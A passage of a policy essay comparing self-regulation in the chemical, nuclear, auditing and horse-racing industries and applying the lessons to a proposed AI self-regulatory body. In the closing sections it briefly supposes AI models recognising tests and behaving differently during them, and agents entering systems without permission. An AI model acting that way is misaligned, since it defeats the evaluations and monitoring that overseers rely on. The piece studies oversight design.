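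AI companies sell to banks and governments as well as the public, and large buyers can afford to investigate a developer. The risk that another firm will rehire a dismissed employee is more like the risk with brokers. If a developer dismissed a manager for hiding test results, a rival short of experienced staff might hire that person within weeks. A public record of such dismissals would help only if every developer had to check it before hiring.

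### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole American chemical industry, and its trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerged in industries that citizens and the government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

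*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes how the programme worked. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so.

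Supporters of the code expected embarrassment to change companies' behaviour in place of penalties. Managers of dirty plants would have to face their peers at meetings, where they could also learn better methods. Sceptics expected companies to join for the sake of their reputations and change very little. They thought the code might even help a polluter by making it look like everyone else.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared plants of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

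This result has a weakness because companies chose whether to join. If the companies with the hardest problems joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might make membership worthwhile for a company without directly affecting emissions from its plant in Louisiana.

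The researchers still found no reduction in pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would have been outside the programme. Emissions across the industry were falling by about 6 per cent a year, so joining cancelled roughly a year of that decline. They had no data on each plant's output and used its number of employees instead, so the size of the increase is less certain than the absence of a benefit.

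#### Outside certification

The association later added a requirement for outside certification, which many proposals for AI also contain. From 2005, members had to hire certifiers to check their management systems at headquarters and at individual plants. Companies also had to report their performance, which the association published on its website, according to Quality Digest.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared emissions from members and non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of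 accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions are easier to measure.

A probable reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing a weak target. Google's procedural audits and the White House Accord have the same flaw. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such audits will change little until someone else sets the targets.

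### Peer pressure at nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also cannot fine its members, but it has been far more demanding. The Three Mile Island accident led to its creation and had threatened every nuclear operator. Thomas points out that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other operators. The team spends weeks watching how staff run the reactor and carry out repairs, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's. Those with poor ratings have to face colleagues who know that an accident at one plant could close their own.

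Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, also expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes operators share the cost of a disaster. According to Thomas, private insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. If the damage exceeds that, every operator must contribute more than $150 million for each of its reactors, whichever plant had the accident.

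The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor, backs up INPO. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) shows how much this mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

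#### How good is INPO's record?

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent or more in most years since 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to less than one. No American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979 and competition in electricity markets later rewarded owners who kept their plants running. Since every operator joined INPO at about the same time, researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty in concentrated industries, and it would also affect studies of an AI body with a dozen members.

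The system has failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years without finding the damage.

Outsiders also cannot read INPO's reports on individual plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy encourages plant staff to admit mistakes, but it keeps people who live near a reactor from judging INPO's work.

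The nuclear industry differs from AI most in how little its operators competed. In INPO's early years, most were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to prevent a shutdown. By contrast, OpenAI could lose customers if it taught Google how to make agents more reliable. Developers might still share information about attacks and near misses, because keeping it secret has less commercial value.

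### How auditors lost self-regulation

American accounting firms inspected one another from the late 1970s until the early 2000s. A firm that audited listed companies normally had another firm review its work every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the profession's association refused to fund the board's plan to check whether auditors were independent of their clients.

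None of the largest firms ever failed a review. The most damaging example involved Enron, an energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Within weeks, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte & Touche. The reviewers had not examined the Enron audit, because reviews excluded work that was the subject of litigation. The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself.

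Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, so the reviews gave clients some information about quality. But critical reviews went to smaller firms. There were only five large firms, so Deloitte knew that another of them would soon review it, and that it might receive a harsh report in return for writing one. A dozen AI developers that tested one another's models would have the same reason to be lenient.

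In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. At most two of its five members can be accountants. Most of its money comes from listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut its budget. Its staff choose which audits to examine, and they visit the largest firms every year.

The new inspectors found many more problems. At the four largest firms, they reported serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still be correct. Inspectors also deliberately choose difficult audits, so the average audit is probably better. Even so, these results differ sharply from those of the earlier system, in which no large firm ever failed.

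A public board can also leak information to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees who had joined the firm and current ones who hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI developers would have an even stronger incentive to obtain hidden test questions from a body that regulated them.

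The board's political position has also become less secure. Regulation (2003), a Cato Institute magazine, already questioned whether more regulation was the answer to failed regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian blocked the provision, and the final law omitted it. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The board survives with new leadership and a smaller budget for 2026. Taking control away from the firms made the board more independent of them but gave politicians more influence over it.

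### Deaths on the racetrack

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) has an unusually simple measure of success, horse deaths per 1,000 race starts. Its track-safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its doping rules in May 2023.

| Year | Tracks under HISA's rules | Tracks outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.23 deaths per 1,000 starts | 1.63 |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

By these figures, deaths fell by 27 per cent in a year at HISA's tracks and rose slightly elsewhere. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The Jockey Club, which keeps the register of American thoroughbreds, recorded a fall in the national rate of racing deaths from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.25 in 2022. HISA's rules came too late to explain much of that fall.

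Tracks outside HISA also differ from those under it in climate, racing surface and types of horses, since they are in only a few states, such as Texas and Louisiana. Horses die less often on synthetic surfaces than on dirt, so a group with more synthetic tracks would look safer even if both groups followed the same rules. A better study would compare each HISA track with its own past and with similar tracks outside HISA.

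Differences in death rates between individual tracks can easily be due to chance. At a rate of 0.90 deaths per 1,000 starts, a track with 2,000 starts a year would average 1.8 deaths a year. By luck alone, it would have none in about one year in six, and four or more in about one year in nine. Neither result would be much evidence of how well the track looked after its horses.

### Conditions that recur

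The table compares the bodies on four conditions that seem to make self-regulation stricter. The judgements are approximate, and there are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes.

| Body | Outside threat | Losses from one member's failure fall on the others | Results that outsiders can count | Compulsory membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Strong, from the SEC | Weakly, since customers can move to another broker | Partly, through complaints and disciplinary records | Yes |
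| Responsible Care | General fear of new laws | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, toxic emissions | Only within the trade association |
| INPO | Strong, from the NRC | Strongly | Yes, shutdowns and output, but not INPO's ratings | In practice |
| Auditors' peer review | The SEC, which mostly left it alone | Weakly until Enron | Rarely, before a client collapsed | For most auditors of listed companies |
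| HISA | The FTC and Congress | Yes, through public anger at racing | Yes, deaths | In most racing states |

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory program, is the most informative case because it met two of the conditions for effective self-policing and still failed. One company's disaster hurt the others, and anyone could look up a plant's emissions. But no regulator was ready to act against a member if the association was too lenient. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had that support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

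#### A threat that responds to the body's work

AI developers face public pressure of the kind that produced Responsible Care. Thomas reports that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that the government can also act suddenly.

In DeMarzo's model, however, the threat works because the government does less when the SRO does more. Developers currently have no such assurance. SAFA's members might face another export order even if it were strict, and the White House, which has already dropped its plan for a regulator, might do nothing if it were lax. Congress could create the right incentive by setting a date after which a public agency would test every frontier model that a recognised body had not tested properly.

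#### Sharing the cost of a failure

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. This is only partly true of AI. A catastrophe would probably bring strict laws for every developer, but rivals may gain from a smaller failure because customers can switch to them, as they could when Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

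A law could make developers share more of the loss. Under a scheme like the nuclear one, each would owe a fixed sum after a disaster at any of them. If 12 developers each owed $1 billion, the fund would hold $12 billion. Every developer would then want to know how the others secured their models. Thomas discusses a different idea, private governance, in which companies that join a certified private body gain protection from lawsuits. All of them could lose that protection if the body lost its certificate because of one member's lapse. He doubts that this would work in bodies with very few members, where peer pressure is weak. It might also punish a careful developer for a lapse that a rival had hidden, so members would need a right to inspect one another or see the body's findings.

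#### Something to count

AI has no accepted safety measure equivalent to horse racing's deaths per 1,000 starts. The disasters that most worry developers have not happened, so a self-regulatory body could accurately report none while the danger grew. Test scores are a poor substitute if models can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

Smaller failures are more promising to measure. A body could count how often agents enter a system without permission for every million hours they work, much as the nuclear industry counts unplanned shutdowns. A company with better monitoring would find more incidents and appear more dangerous, but evaluators could correct for this by planting harmless test incidents and measuring how many each company's monitoring caught. Developers would also need a common definition of an hour of work, since one might run a thousand small agents for a task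 that another gives to a single large one.

#### Everyone inside

AI developers are not required to join a self-regulatory body, and SAFA could not make them. In the chemical industry, companies that polluted more were more likely to join, perhaps because they wanted the protection of a good reputation. The opposite could happen in AI, where the developers most worried about safety might join SAFA while sceptics such as Meta stayed out. Either way, the members' average record would be weak evidence of what SAFA had achieved, and a developer outside it could still cause a disaster that led to new laws for all developers.

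Two features of the AI industry make the problem easier. Thomas argues that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch the thousands of brokers among whom Bernard Madoff could hide. Frontier developers also depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and a law could use those suppliers to reach developers that refused to join.

### Steele's case for public oversight

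Graham Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026, argues from the history of financial crises that AI self-regulation must not replace a broader public framework. The evidence mostly supports him. INPO, backed by the NRC, was strict, while Responsible Care had no comparable regulator and achieved little. The SEC supervised the NASD during the odd-eighths scandal, so a public agency must also be willing to use its powers.

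The record of public agencies is a reason for caution about relying on government alone. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud and the NRC missed the hole at Davis-Besse, though in each case a private body missed it too. In Van Koten and Ortmann's numerical example, customers do worse with the government alone than with a lenient SRO alone, but this result depends on the assumption that government investigations cost four times as much. Steele's position, which leaves room for an SRO as one part of the system, fits this evidence better than choosing one or the other.

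A wider framework would also cover harms that an SRO has no reason to examine. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want representation for civil society and a voice for creators, users and people affected by AI. An SRO for frontier developers would concentrate on catastrophic risks, and Thomas accepts that it would not deal with lost jobs or copyright. Those problems would need other laws, even if the developers policed one another well.
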